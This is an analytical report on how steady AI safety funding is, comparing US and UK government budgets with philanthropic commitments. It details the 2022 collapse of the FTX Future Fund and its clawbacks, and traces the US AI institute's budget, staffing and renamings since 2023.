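# How steady is the money for AI safety? Government budgets and philanthropic commitments compared

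## How each kind of money is promised and how it can be withdrawn

AI safety work is research, testing and policy work meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, either through misuse or by acting in ways their developers did not intend. It includes studying how to train models that behave reliably, training people who want to enter the field, and testing new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons. AI companies pay for much of this work themselves, and most of the rest of the money comes from governments and philanthropists.

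Philanthropists now provide far more money for AI safety than governments do. DSIT (2025), the British science and technology department, plans to spend £60 million a year on its AI Security Institute (the UK institute). Its American counterpart (the US institute), a unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that has been renamed twice, has about $11 million, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026). Together, the two budgets come to roughly $100 million a year. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest from a platform for public grantmaking, lists thirteen funders whose expected giving for 2026 totals about $1.85 billion, with some double counting where one funder passes money to another. More than half of that comes from Coefficient Giving. The comparison is rough because the government figures are yearly budgets, while many of the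 philanthropic ones are commitments that recipients will spend over two or three years. Some projects also combine government and philanthropic money. The UK institute's Alignment Project, a pooled research fund of over £27 million, has the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences among its backers, along with companies such as Anthropic and Microsoft.

Funding can be large without being steady. An institute can lose staff while its budget stays the same, and a pledge can go unpaid for years without being withdrawn. An institute can also keep its money and staff but be ordered to work on something else. We therefore need to track the amount promised, the amount paid, the permitted purpose and the staff separately.

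### The public dollar

American agencies begin asking for money about eighteen months before the year in which they will spend it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Executive Budget Process* (2025), an agency sends its request in the autumn to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the President's budget office. OMB replies with a "passback", which gives the amounts it will allow and sometimes includes policy changes, and the agency can appeal. The President then sends Congress a consolidated budget, due on the first Monday in February, but Congress does not have to follow it.

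That request can cut a parent agency's funding while increasing the funding of a unit inside it. For fiscal 2027 the administration asked for $853.9 million for NIST, against $1,847.1 million enacted for 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026). That comparison overstates the cut, since $663.2 million of the 2026 money was for earmarks, which are local projects picked by members of Congress. Without the earmarks, NIST's funding would fall 28%, from $1,183.9 million to $854.0 million, based on the figures in Gates and Szakal. Within that smaller total, the US institute's funding would rise from $11.0 million to $28.0 million.

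Congress sets up programmes through one kind of law, an authorization, and funds them through another, an appropriation. An authorization may name a sum, but Congress has no duty to provide it, as Saturno and Lynch (2023) point out in *The Appropriations Process*. The sum works as a procedural ceiling. So a large sum authorized in an AI bill is weak evidence that anyone will be paid. Congress can also fund a programme that has no current authorization. A permanent authorization does add legal standing, because abolishing a body created by statute normally takes another statute.

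The money comes from an appropriation, normally for one fiscal year, October to September. Twelve subcommittees in each chamber draft one bill apiece, and each bill typically grants a lump sum to each account. NIST's research account received $1,249.2 million for 2026, and the US institute's $11.0 million is less than 1% of that. Congress can specify funding for a unit this small in the law, but more often the detail is in the committee reports that accompany the bill. Those reports do not bind agencies, but Saturno and Lynch note that agencies tend to heed them.

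Congress usually passes its spending bills late. Between fiscal 1977 and 2023 it passed all the regular ones on time in four years, most recently for fiscal 1997, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Budget Process Timeline* puts final action in recent years anywhere between December and May. Until then, continuing resolutions fund agencies, mostly at the previous year's rate, and most of them forbid new programmes. This gives an established unit some protection, but a unit that hopes to more than double its budget has to wait. If Congress doesn't pass a continuing resolution either, a shutdown follows and the agency sends most of its staff home.

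A continuing resolution can also provide less than the previous year's sum. The one that covered all of fiscal 2025 cut NIST's research account by $223 million, or 20.6%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2026 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2025). The whole cut came from removing earmarks, so the drop in the account total was not a cut to NIST's laboratory work. The same law made certain emergency funds available only if the President agreed that they were for an emergency. The administration agreed to $1.441 billion of the $2.000 billion for the group of agencies that includes NIST.

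Once the appropriation is law, OMB still has to release the money. This step, called apportionment, divides it by quarter or by project, and its official purpose is to stop agencies from running out early. President Trump signed NIST's 2026 appropriation on January 23, nearly four months into the fiscal year. On February 21 OMB (2026) released another 15 calendar days' worth of money for the research account. It released 15 more days' worth on March 6, and on March 20 it extended the supply to April 10. On that day, eleven weeks after the signing, OMB approved a new schedule for the account. NIST's spending plan, which divides the year's money among programmes, was also pending. Gates and Szakal marked it "under Executive Branch review" in their March timeline and kept the entry in June. None of these documents records a loss to the US institute. But a manager with only fifteen days of money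 assured can meet the payroll and little else, and would be rash to recruit or sign a long contract.

Delay of this kind can become refusal. In the summer of 2019 OMB used footnotes in its apportionments to hold back military aid that Congress had voted for Ukraine, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, ruled that OMB had broken the Impoundment Control Act of 1974. That act gives the President two lawful ways to withhold money. A deferral postpones spending, and GAO's *Impoundment Control Act* lists the permitted grounds as contingencies, savings from greater efficiency or changed requirements, and specific legal authority. Disagreement with the programme is not one of them. A rescission cancels the money permanently, but only if Congress passes the proposal within 45 days of continuous session. Otherwise the executive must release the funds.

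In August 2025 the White House tested the limits of this rule by proposing to cancel nearly $5 billion of foreign aid that, according to the Congressional Research Service, would expire in fewer than 45 days. If the executive can withhold such money until it expires, it can cancel the funding without a vote in Congress. OMB defends this "pocket rescission" by arguing that the act limits late deferrals but has no provision on late rescissions. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pocket Rescissions and the Impoundment Control Act*, GAO answers that this reading would conflict with the Constitution's requirements for making law. NIST's research account is less exposed to this tactic because its money has no expiry date.

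Agencies also redirect money themselves. They need specific permission in law to move it between accounts, but they can generally move it within an account unless a statute restricts this. Budget officials call moves within an account reprogramming, and Congress often demands notice of them. The 2023 act for the Department of Homeland Security, for example, required notice before the department added more than $5 million or 10%, whichever was less, to an existing programme. The US institute shares an account with the rest of NIST's research, so reprogramming is the least visible way to raise or cut its budget.

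Hiring is the last step, and an office can lose its staff even if it spends all the money Congress gave it. When the Department of Homeland Security laid off staff at three oversight offices in March 2025, GAO found no illegal withholding of funds. Migrant Insider's *DHS Mass Layoffs Pass Legal Muster* quotes the reasoning that layoffs to save money are lawful under the 1974 act so long as other allowable spending absorbs the savings.

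### The public pound

Britain plans further ahead. A spending review fixes each department's budget for several years, and the department then divides the money among its programmes. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that the June 2025 review provided £240 million for the UK institute. DSIT later spread the sum evenly over the four years to March 2030.

DSIT's published allocations cover four years, a long horizon by American standards, but the department calls them a guide. It keeps the right to move money between years, to reuse what a programme doesn't spend and to "deprioritise investment that is not delivering the outcomes expected". The institute accounts for about 0.4% of the department's research plans. Because it is a directorate of the department, a decision to shrink it would be largely internal.

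Parliament also votes the money year by year, in a Main Estimate and later a Supplementary Estimate, and the totals can change considerably in between. For 2025/26, DSIT's final day-to-day budget was £1,177.5 million, nearly three times the figure in the spending review, while its capital budget, which includes most research money, was 1.2% below the review's figure. DSIT told Parliament that its 2026/27 plan includes money carried over from 2025/26. A multi-year settlement is best read as a strong default that the next review, a new government or a minister short of money can change.

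### The philanthropic dollar

Philanthropic money starts as private wealth, often company shares, that no law obliges the owner to give away. Its steadiness depends heavily on how fully the owner has already given it up. An endowed foundation holds assets that the donor has given away for good, so it goes on making grants if the donor loses interest or dies, though its trustees may change priorities and its investments may fall. A living donor who funds year by year keeps the assets and decides again each time. Most large AI safety funding is closer to the second arrangement. Coefficient Giving depends mainly on two living donors, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, although its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) describes a deliberate move towards having many donors. The OpenAI Foundation owns its assets, but they consist largely of a stake in one AI company, so a fall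 in that company's value could reduce its grants just as a donor changing their mind could.

An intermediary organisation usually investigates potential recipients and recommends grants to the donor. Longview Philanthropy, for instance, advises wealthy donors and moves most of its money through recommendations. A recommendation can be withdrawn before the money is paid. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises grant rounds for the investor Jaan Tallinn and others, withdrew its recommendation of a grant to the researcher John Wentworth because of public statements it found objectionable. Wentworth had already received an earlier, smaller grant, according to Manifund, but the funders declined to pay the rest. Some promises also depend on other donors contributing. Tallinn offered $10 million to the first round of another grantmaking venture, Lightcone Commons, on condition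 that others put in $10 million.

A philanthropic funder can decide very quickly. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, a typical grant now needs active approval from just one person besides the staff member who investigated it. A $10 million grant for a new institute for mathematicians went through 12 days after the first conversation. An American agency planning a new programme on the ordinary budget calendar would wait a year and a half. This speed helps recipients get funded, but with so few people involved, there are also few who could object if the funder decided to stop.

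After approval, money often arrives in instalments, so the amount paid is often well below the amount announced. By late September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation had announced seven commitments worth $815 million across all its programmes. It had approved grant agreements for more than $750 million of that and paid out nearly $200 million. This gap is normal for new multi-year grants and does not mean that anyone has broken a promise. Other promises seem to lapse before any money is paid. The Navigation Fund, the foundation of the technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety. Manifund reports that the money does not seem to have materialised and that the announcement is no longer on the fund's website.

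Renewal is the last point at which funding can be lost, and perhaps the most common, because a funder can let a grant lapse without breaking any agreement. Coefficient Giving recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Other money still comes a year at a time. In global health, Coefficient Giving's board approved its 2026 funds for the recommendations of the charity evaluator GiveWell only in December 2025. A charity with one dominant funder depends on the date of that decision much as a government agency depends on the start of the fiscal year, but the charity has no continuing resolution to keep it funded if the decision is late.

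### Measuring steadiness

The simplest measure of how much funding varies from year to year is the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the yearly sums divided by their average. Because it has no units, it works for comparing a funder that spends millions with one that spends billions.

Suppose funder A pays 10 in each of four years and funder B pays 4, 16, 6 and 14. Both pay 40 in total, an average of 10 a year. B's payments differ from that average by 6, 6, 4 and 4. The squares of those differences add up to 104, a quarter of that is 26, and the square root of 26 is about 5.1. Dividing that by the average of 10 gives B a coefficient of variation of 0.51, while A's is zero because its payments are the same every year.

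The largest fall is the biggest percentage drop from a peak to the following low. For B it is 62.5%, from 16 to 6. This measure matters more to anyone with salaries to pay, and the two measures can give very different results. For example, a third funder, C, pays the same sums as B but in rising order, so its largest fall is zero.

| Funder | Yearly payments | Average | Coefficient of variation | Largest fall |
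|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| B | 4, 16, 6, 14 | 10 | 0.51 | 62.5% |
| C | 4, 6, 14, 16 | 10 | 0.51 | 0% |

C has the same coefficient of variation as B, even though C's grantees never had a bad year. The same problem arises in AI safety. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. If the 2026 figure is $1 billion, the coefficient of variation is about 0.71, which is worse than B's, but all of that variation comes from growth.

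Length of commitment is the number of years ahead for which a funder has named a sum. The US institute has funding named for one year and the UK institute for four, while Coefficient Giving's larger grants run for two or three. A stated length can still be vague. The German investor Jan Beckers has committed €50 million to a new AI safety fund "over three to seven years", which could mean anywhere from about €7 million to nearly €17 million a year.

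The share of promised money that has been paid is disbursements divided by commitments on a given date. By September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation had paid roughly a quarter of the $815 million it had promised. That share is ordinary six months after a promise is made, but it is a default if the term has ended.

A mandate change is a change in what an institution must or may work on. It has no formula, and it can happen while every number above stays the same. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, the US institute's present mission includes testing models for cyber and biological risks and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. Someone who cares about the testing would judge the same budget very differently from someone who cares about guarding against foreign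 regulation.

A steady sum can also be too small. If the work costs 30 a year, funder A reliably pays too little, while B at least pays for half of it in a good year. At 3% inflation, the UK institute's flat £60 million would buy about £55 million worth of work by the last year of the plan, and salaries for AI researchers and the price of their computing power may well rise faster than that. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, $160 million to a new research organisation called Resolution, is worth about two years of the UK institute's budget.

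### Two predictions

Observers disagree about what to expect from these arrangements. On one view, a public programme that survives its first few years becomes harder to cut, because its staff, the firms that deal with it and the legislators who voted for it all have reasons to keep it, and the next budget starts from what it received last time. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns on AI policy, took this view when the US institute was renamed in 2025. Its statement, in MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, attributed the survival of the institute's core mission to bipartisan support from lawmakers, industry groups and the public.

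Zhang (2026), in *Multiple science agencies escape Trump's proposed cuts*, reported that Congress rejected most of the deep cuts to science budgets that the White House proposed for fiscal 2026, and gave NIST a slight increase. Excluding earmarks, however, NIST's increase came from construction money, and funding for its laboratory programmes fell from $857.2 million to $843.9 million. For 2027, the House version restored all $175 million of a manufacturing support scheme that the administration wanted to end, but gave the laboratories $725.4 million, slightly less than the administration had requested. Some programmes evidently have defenders in Congress, but an $11 million testing unit inside a large account cannot count on the same protection.

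The opposing view is that private donors make the better base because they face no elections and can commit for longer. Funders tend to imply this more than they argue it. Lisa Beckers, who runs the fund to which Jan Beckers promised €50 million, has called for "more independent capital" to support people in the field. The Astralis Foundation, which pools money from more than a dozen donors, accepts none from governments or the major AI companies. Coefficient Giving argues that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money now is worth more to them than money in two years. It also makes grants that last longer than a congressional appropriation.

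The claim about elections is true but incomplete. An election has a set date and comes with a public debate, whereas a donor can reconsider at any time, and grantees may learn of it only when a renewal fails to arrive. The claim about longer commitments holds when grants are compared with the American budget, but not with the British one, whose four-year plan is longer than the two- and three-year grants above. Direct government funding for research can also be shorter than those grants. AI Forge, an American government programme for university work on AI control and interpretability, offers one-year awards of about $1.5 million.

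Much of the disagreement is about what happens to funding under political or financial pressure. Those who favor government funding expect public budgets to fall only slightly after a change of administration. Their case would be seriously weakened if an institute kept its appropriation but lost its staff or its purpose. Those who favor donors expect them to pay nearly all of what they promised, including in years when their own fortunes shrink, which cannot be tested while markets are rising.

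## The collapse of the FTX Future Fund in 2022

One large donor to AI safety has already failed in a falling market. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt, and the FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund less than nine months old, collapsed with it. Some grantees never received money the fund had promised them, and others faced demands to return money they had already spent.

### A fund without an endowment

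The FTX Future Fund opened on February 28, 2022. It planned to distribute at least $100 million that year, and possibly as much as $1 billion, according to its *Announcing the Future Fund* (2022). AI safety was one of several interests, alongside economic growth, preventing pandemics and improving institutions. Most of the money came from Sam Bankman-Fried, FTX's founder, with major contributions from three colleagues. Bankman-Fried was part of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers, and had gone into finance to give the earnings away.

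The fund's team of four set out to spend quickly. It gave more than 100 outsiders, called regrantors, budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars each, and usually checked their proposals within 72 hours. A three-week open call brought in more than 1,700 applications. By the end of June, the fund had reported 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million.

| How the fund chose the grant | All grants | Total | AI grants | AI total |
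|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 25 | $73 million | 1 | $5 million |
| Regrantors | 168 | $31 million | 60 | $11 million |
| Open call | 69 | $27 million | 15 | $5 million |
| All (rounded separately) | 262 | $132 million | 76 | $20 million |

AI projects received 29% of the grants but only 15% of the money. Most of the AI grants came through regrantors, who gave mostly small sums (110 of their 168 grants were for less than $50,000). Regrantors supported many independent AI safety researchers, as one regrant recipient recalls in Aceso Under Glass' *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite*. Independent researchers seldom have financial reserves, so the fund's AI grantees were poorly prepared for a sudden loss of funding.

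The fund had no endowment. It passed on money from Bankman-Fried's businesses, so it could keep its promises only while those businesses could pay. In early November, a news report described a conflict of interest between FTX and Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm. Customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, but FTX had already spent, invested or given away much of the money, according to the December 2022 article *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI*. In 2024, a court sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for taking customers' money to cover Alameda's risky bets, according to Claims Journal's *FTX Cleared to Repay Billions in Settlements After Bankruptcy Plan OK* (2024).

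The fund's whole team resigned on November 10, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. In their resignation letter, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that they could no longer process grants and had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the businesses behind the fund. If Bankman-Fried had set up an endowment in 2021 or 2022, the grants might still have been lost, because bankruptcy law would have let FTX's creditors pursue that money too.

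### Grants, promises and an investment

News reports gave different totals for FTX's giving, depending on what they counted. Fortune (2022) put the Future Fund's awards at $160 million as of September 1, which leaves out grants made through regrantors. According to the fund's own figures, reported in ChainCatcher's *The FTX charity fund Future Fund has committed over $210 million* (2022), staff had committed more than $160 million by that date and regrantors more than $50 million. On that count, commitments had grown by almost $80 million in two months.

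The $210 million includes both money paid and money only promised, without separating the two. In their resignation letter, the team gave a rough idea of the unpaid part, saying they expected that there were "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor". Press coverage by Kahn (2022), *Why Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX debacle is roiling A.I. research*, went further than the letter, reporting that the fund would be unable to honour "most" of its grants.

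Another, much larger count put FTX's gifts and promises at more than $530 million, to over 70 organisations working on AI. About 94% of this was a $500 million purchase of Anthropic shares, part of a $580 million funding round led by Bankman-Fried. Anthropic kept the money after the bankruptcy, because FTX's new managers could sell the shares to other investors. By May 2024 they had sold about two-thirds of the stake for $884 million, according to the New York Times report quoted in Marginal Revolution's *FTX Customers Poised to Recover All Funds Lost in Collapse* (2024). That is more than four times what the Future Fund had committed by September 2022.

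The Future Fund had earmarked the remaining $30 million or so for AI safety, including $1.5 million for Cornell University and $1.25 million for the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to make AI systems act in line with human interests. This was about 14% of the fund's commitments, which fits the share in the June figures. Using the $530 million to measure what AI safety lost overstates the loss almost eighteenfold, and even $30 million is too high if some grantees had received their money and were able to keep it.

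### How clawback works

The managers of a bankrupt company have to collect what they can for its creditors, and the law lets them demand some past payments back. *Thoughts on legal concerns surrounding the FTX situation*, by a lawyer at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, describes two main ways to do this.

A preference claim covers payments made in the 90 days before the bankruptcy, in this case from about August 11, 2022. It is meant to stop a failing company from paying its favourite creditors first. A fraudulent conveyance claim reaches back two years. It applies if the company made the payment to defraud its creditors, and it can also apply if the company was insolvent and received less than "reasonably equivalent" value for its money. A donor gets little or nothing of market value for a gift, so a gift from an insolvent company is open to this claim even when everyone involved acted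 honestly. The Future Fund existed for less than nine months, so all its grants fell within the two-year window.

A 1998 law protects some charitable gifts from clawback, but it covers only gifts from individuals, and it doesn't apply when the donor intended to defraud creditors. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, a grantee that FTX sued, argues that the law treats charities too harshly and notes that several judges have called for reform. A commenter disagreed, arguing that the charity at least did some good work with the money, while the fraud victims got nothing. The commenter added that a shorter clawback window would encourage the owner of a failing business to give everything to a favourite cause before creditors could claim it.

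FTX's new managers first asked recipients to return the money voluntarily. They set up a way to do so on December 19, 2022, and later wrote to politicians and other recipients asking for repayment by February 28, 2023, as reported in Crowdfund Insider's *FTX Debtors Send Messages to Recipients of "Avoidable" Donations*. Their lawyers worked through a list of more than 1,200 charitable donations, starting with the largest, and decided that the smallest would cost more to pursue than they would bring in. By the spring of 2024 they had collected about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without suing anyone, an average of at most about $1.4 million each, according to the court-appointed examiner's findings quoted in *FTX Examiner Report*. The list covers donations from the whole FTX group, including many outside AI, so the $70 million is not a share of the Future Fund's $210 million.

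The deadline for new lawsuits passed in November 2024, two years after the bankruptcy. Grantees were probably safe if FTX had not sued them by then and they had not signed an agreement to extend the deadline, according to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*. A demand letter did not extend it. Grantees outside the United States could be less certain. One in New Zealand was still waiting for a six-year limit there to expire, but was not very worried because the grant was small.

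For two years, then, grantees could not be sure of keeping money that FTX had already paid them. The damage therefore extended beyond unpaid promises. A cautious manager would leave the money unspent, so even a grant paid in full could fail to support any work.

### What happened to the grantees

A separate foundation run by Bankman-Fried and his brother had promised ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, $5 million over three years. It paid the first $1.6 million, but after the collapse it put the instalments due in April 2023 and April 2024 on hold. ProPublica then decided to return the $1.6 million, according to PYMNTS's *Nonprofit Newsroom ProPublica to Return Grant From Bankman-Fried Foundation*, which left it with none of the grant.

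The Alignment Research Center had spent little of its $1.25 million grant when FTX failed. It concluded in *Funding from FTX* (2022) that the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, set it aside, and said it might reconsider if they were unexpectedly repaid in full. It returned the grant in 2024, minus its legal and administrative costs. By then customers were doing much better than expected. The plan a court approved in October 2024 promised to repay 98% of them within 60 days of taking effect, though they missed out on most of the rise in bitcoin's price since 2022. Claims Journal also reported that FTX's shareholders, who would normally get nothing in a bankruptcy, could receive up to $230 million, more than three times what the nonprofits had returned by the spring.

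Effective Ventures, a pair of British and American charities that housed many effective altruist projects, made one of the largest repayments. *EV updates* announced in December 2023 that the two charities had paid $26,786,503, equal to everything they had received from FTX in 2022. About $22.5 million came from the American charity, according to the court motion discussed in Habryka's *Quick takes*. Some of the money was FTX's own, and the rest came from donors who had agreed to let it be used for the settlement, so ordinary donations to the projects were not at risk. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which supports university research on threats to humanity's survival, reported that it had also returned all its FTX money under a settlement. Stanford University promised to return more than $5.5 million, most of it for pandemic research, according to Blockworks' *Stanford University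 to return FTX donations worth $5.5M*.

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research nonprofit, received at least $6.5 million from FTX between May and September 2022. After it rejected requests for information about the payments, FTX's managers asked the court for a subpoena on October 25, 2023, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023) and PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried's Payment to AI Nonprofit*.

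FTX's managers went further with Lightcone, which runs the discussion sites LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, and sued it for about $5 million. Lightcone had received about $4 million in grants and had spent almost all of it by the time of the collapse, mostly on those sites and on offices for researchers. The other $1 million was a deposit on a property purchase. Habryka says Lightcone never owned the deposit, which was still held by the company that handled the sale. By his account, Lightcone offered before the lawsuit to settle for about $700,000, a large part of its remaining assets, and FTX's side refused without making a counter-offer. Lightcone had already run out of money in early 2023 and stayed in debt until around the third quarter. Several lawyers had advised it not to answer FTX's letters, and Habryka now considers that advice a mistake.

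Small grantees often kept their money, mainly because suing them wasn't worth the cost. But some who had received less than $50,000 got demand letters and had to think about hiring a lawyer. One such grantee waited until the deadline had passed and then gave the whole sum to global health and poverty charities, so neither the creditors nor the original project got any of it.

### The rescue

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was the obvious funder to step in. It had no money in FTX, but it was also under strain, partly because Meta's share price had fallen. On the day the Future Fund team resigned, Open Philanthropy announced a pause of about a month on most new commitments in AI, biosecurity and effective altruism community-building. It said it would honour existing commitments, keep making some urgent grants and prevent damaging disruption to its core grantees. It also said it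 would raise its standard for new grants because more projects were now competing for its money, which made funding scarcer even for groups that had never received money from FTX.

Readers disagreed about how much of the gap Open Philanthropy should fill. One urged it to spend considerably more over the following year. Another argued that the talent, the project ideas and the Future Fund's vetting were all still available, so each extra dollar should now achieve an unusual amount. On this view, Open Philanthropy could ask the former team which grants it was most enthusiastic about and start with those. Others replied that FTX's approval did not prove a project was good, and that keeping weak projects alive for years would be a waste. They preferred exit grants of about three months, to give people time to find other work.

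Open Philanthropy's policy fell between these positions. Six days after announcing the pause, it invited applications from people whose funding had never arrived, people who wanted to set their FTX money aside for creditors, and others the collapse had affected. It asked for very little paperwork and aimed to answer by the applicant's deadline, or within six weeks if the matter wasn't urgent. But it judged these projects by the same standard as its other grants, with some allowance for the value of continuity, and warned that it might reject a sizeable fraction. It did not plan to insure grantees against clawback. A commenter pointed out that creditors are more likely to sue, and less willing to settle, when they know someone else will pay.

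In November 2022, Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Center* grant gave the center $1,250,000 over two years, the same amount the center was setting aside for FTX's creditors. Open Philanthropy described the grant as general support, so the match may be a coincidence, but the center said that other supporters were happy to fill the gap in its funding.

Lightcone fared worse. It asked both Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund for money to return to FTX's creditors. Open Philanthropy declined, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant barely covered Lightcone's existing debts. The Long-Term Future Fund, another possible source of small grants for AI safety, had itself received about $750,000 of FTX money through Effective Ventures.

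Open Philanthropy eventually recorded $753,162 in grants to help individual former Future Fund grantees change careers. This is the only total it labelled as rescue money. It excludes grants to organisations, which Open Philanthropy listed separately, so it is not the whole rescue, though people sometimes treat it that way. It also includes grants to people outside AI. Because the grants were meant to help people leave their projects, they replaced some of the grantees' income but did not fund the work FTX had agreed to pay for.

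These figures show only roughly how much of the gap other funders filled. The career grants and the Alignment Research Center's grant add up to about $2.0 million, or 7% of the $30 million earmarked for AI safety. The true share is probably a good deal higher, because other organisations received grants that nobody has added up. Five months after Open Philanthropy's call, a reader asked how many grants it had led to and how large they were, but got no reply. The gap was also smaller than $30 million, since some grantees kept what they had received. Most likely, groups Open Philanthropy already rated highly were covered within weeks or a few months, while many small or unproven projects got a short exit grant or nothing.

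The collapse also ended the fund's future grants. If the fund had kept earmarking $30 million roughly every eight months, AI safety would have received more than $40 million a year. No other funder took over that budget in 2022. Open Philanthropy's later growth more than made up for the lost money, but it came too late for researchers whose income had stopped in November 2022.

### An exceptional fraud or a warning about concentration

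One view is that we can learn little about philanthropy from the collapse, because a crime caused it. Most donors who lose money lose it through falling investments, which rarely wipe out a fortune in a week. The best evidence for this view is Open Philanthropy, which had no exposure to FTX, kept its existing commitments even as its own assets fell, and still expected to spend billions of dollars on the same causes over the coming decades. Bankman-Fried's case alone can't be used to estimate how often donors default, just as one closed agency couldn't be used to estimate the rate for governments.

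The other view is that the fraud exposed an existing weakness. AI safety had very few large donors, so losing one forced the largest remaining donor to reconsider its grants across the whole field. Kahn warned at the time that because many donors and researchers were connected to effective altruism, a scandal involving one of them could discourage students from joining the field and make other donors more cautious. Effective Ventures decided to turn the projects it housed into independent organisations, partly because the events of 2022 had made the drawbacks of centralisation much clearer.

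The case for treating the collapse as a warning is stronger, because much of the harm did not depend on the fraud. If FTX had lost its money through honest mistakes, the fund would still have broken its promises and Open Philanthropy would still have had more applicants than before. Clawback can also follow an honest bankruptcy, if the donor is a company that was insolvent when it gave. The fraud added the scandal, a wider legal basis for clawback and perhaps some of the collapse's speed.

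Having more donors would help make funding steadier, but less so if their fortunes rise and fall together. Bankman-Fried's wealth came from cryptocurrency and much of Open Philanthropy's from technology shares, and both fell in 2022. A grantee can limit its exposure by not relying on one donor for everything, as Lightcone partly did. Its head had heard that Bankman-Fried was dishonest but accepted FTX grants anyway, reasoning that this would leave more of the other funders' money for other organizations. When Lightcone needed a loan to buy property, however, it chose a different funder because a long-term tie to FTX seemed too risky.

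## The US institute's budget, staff and names since 2023

Unlike the FTX Future Fund, which collapsed because its money ran out, the US institute has been funded steadily, at about $10 million a year. President Biden's administration announced it in November 2023 as a unit of NIST that would test advanced AI models with the cooperation of the companies that build them. In three years it has changed its name twice, lost at least three directors and taken on a different mission, and in 2026 it stopped publishing its assessments of AI systems.

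### A small and nearly flat budget

Congress first funded the institute in fiscal 2024, with up to $10 million within NIST's research account. The continuing resolution for 2025 largely repeated the previous year's amounts, apart from earmarks, and the 2026 act again set a limit of $10 million. The table gives amounts in millions of dollars, and a dash means the bill summaries give no separate figure.

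| Fiscal year and stage | US institute | NIST laboratories, without earmarks | NIST in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, enacted | up to 10 | 857 | about 1,460 |
| 2025, enacted | about 10 | 857 | 1,157 |
| 2026, Senate committee | – | – | about 1,600 |
| 2026, enacted | up to 10 (11 by NIST's count) | 844 | 1,847 |
| 2027, president's request | 27 or 28 | 729 | 854 |
| 2027, House committee | – | 725 | 1,300 |
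| 2027, Senate draft | – | – | about 1,100 |

Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* reports that the statement accompanying the 2026 act set aside "no less than" $55 million for all of NIST's AI research and measurement work, and "up to" $10 million for the institute. The $55 million pays for many teams besides the institute. Because the $10 million is a maximum, NIST could have spent less on the institute without going against the statement.

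People who want Congress to spend more tend to leave out the words "up to" when they cite the institute's $10 million. In April, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation and 25 other organisations, including universities, think tanks and software firms, asked House appropriators for a bigger NIST budget. Their letter described the $10 million simply as "allocated" to the institute (ARI, 2026). The difference seems to have been small in practice, as NIST's budget office counts $11.0 million for the institute in 2026, slightly more than the limit. That is about a fifth of NIST's $56.0 million for AI this year, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing for a July hearing.

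The 2027 request is also given as two different figures, $27 million in the committee's briefing and $28.0 million in NIST's slides. The briefing's figure is the existing $11 million plus $16.053 million of new money. The figure in NIST's slides seems to include the whole $17.0 million increase for AI, of which $0.947 million is routine adjustments. Either way, the administration wants to raise the institute's budget to about two and a half times its existing level.

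NIST's total budget looks far more erratic than the institute's share of it, mostly because of changes in earmarks. The total was a poor guide to the institute's prospects, since it pointed to a crisis in 2025 and a boom in 2026 that didn't happen.

### A new president, dismissals and the first new name

The institute began as part of a voluntary arrangement in which leading AI companies agreed to share details of their models with it and to follow the Biden administration's testing guidelines. No statute had set it up, so no law prevented the next administration from closing it or giving it different work.

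President Trump took office in January 2025 and within days signed an order called "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". The institute's first director left in February. Later that month, the press reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss nearly 500 probationary staff, recent hires who have the least job protection of federal employees. The plan was an especially serious threat to the institute because an office little more than a year old consists largely of such staff. In early March the Commerce Department, NIST's parent, dismissed about 70 probationary staff across NIST.

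The law that funded NIST for the rest of the fiscal year passed the same month and left laboratory funding unchanged, so the appropriation did not reflect the actual and threatened dismissals. The count of 70 dismissals also understates the effect, because a threat of dismissal can lead staff to leave even when the employer does not carry it out. An engineer who can earn far more at an AI company has good reason to start looking for another job once the dismissals are in the news.

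In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from its name. The original institute had dealt with risks to public safety and individual rights as well as national security. CAISI was to be the AI industry's main point of contact in government and to concentrate on what its mission statement calls "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It was also to assess rival countries' AI systems, look for backdoors and other hidden malicious behaviour in them, and work for American dominance of international standards.

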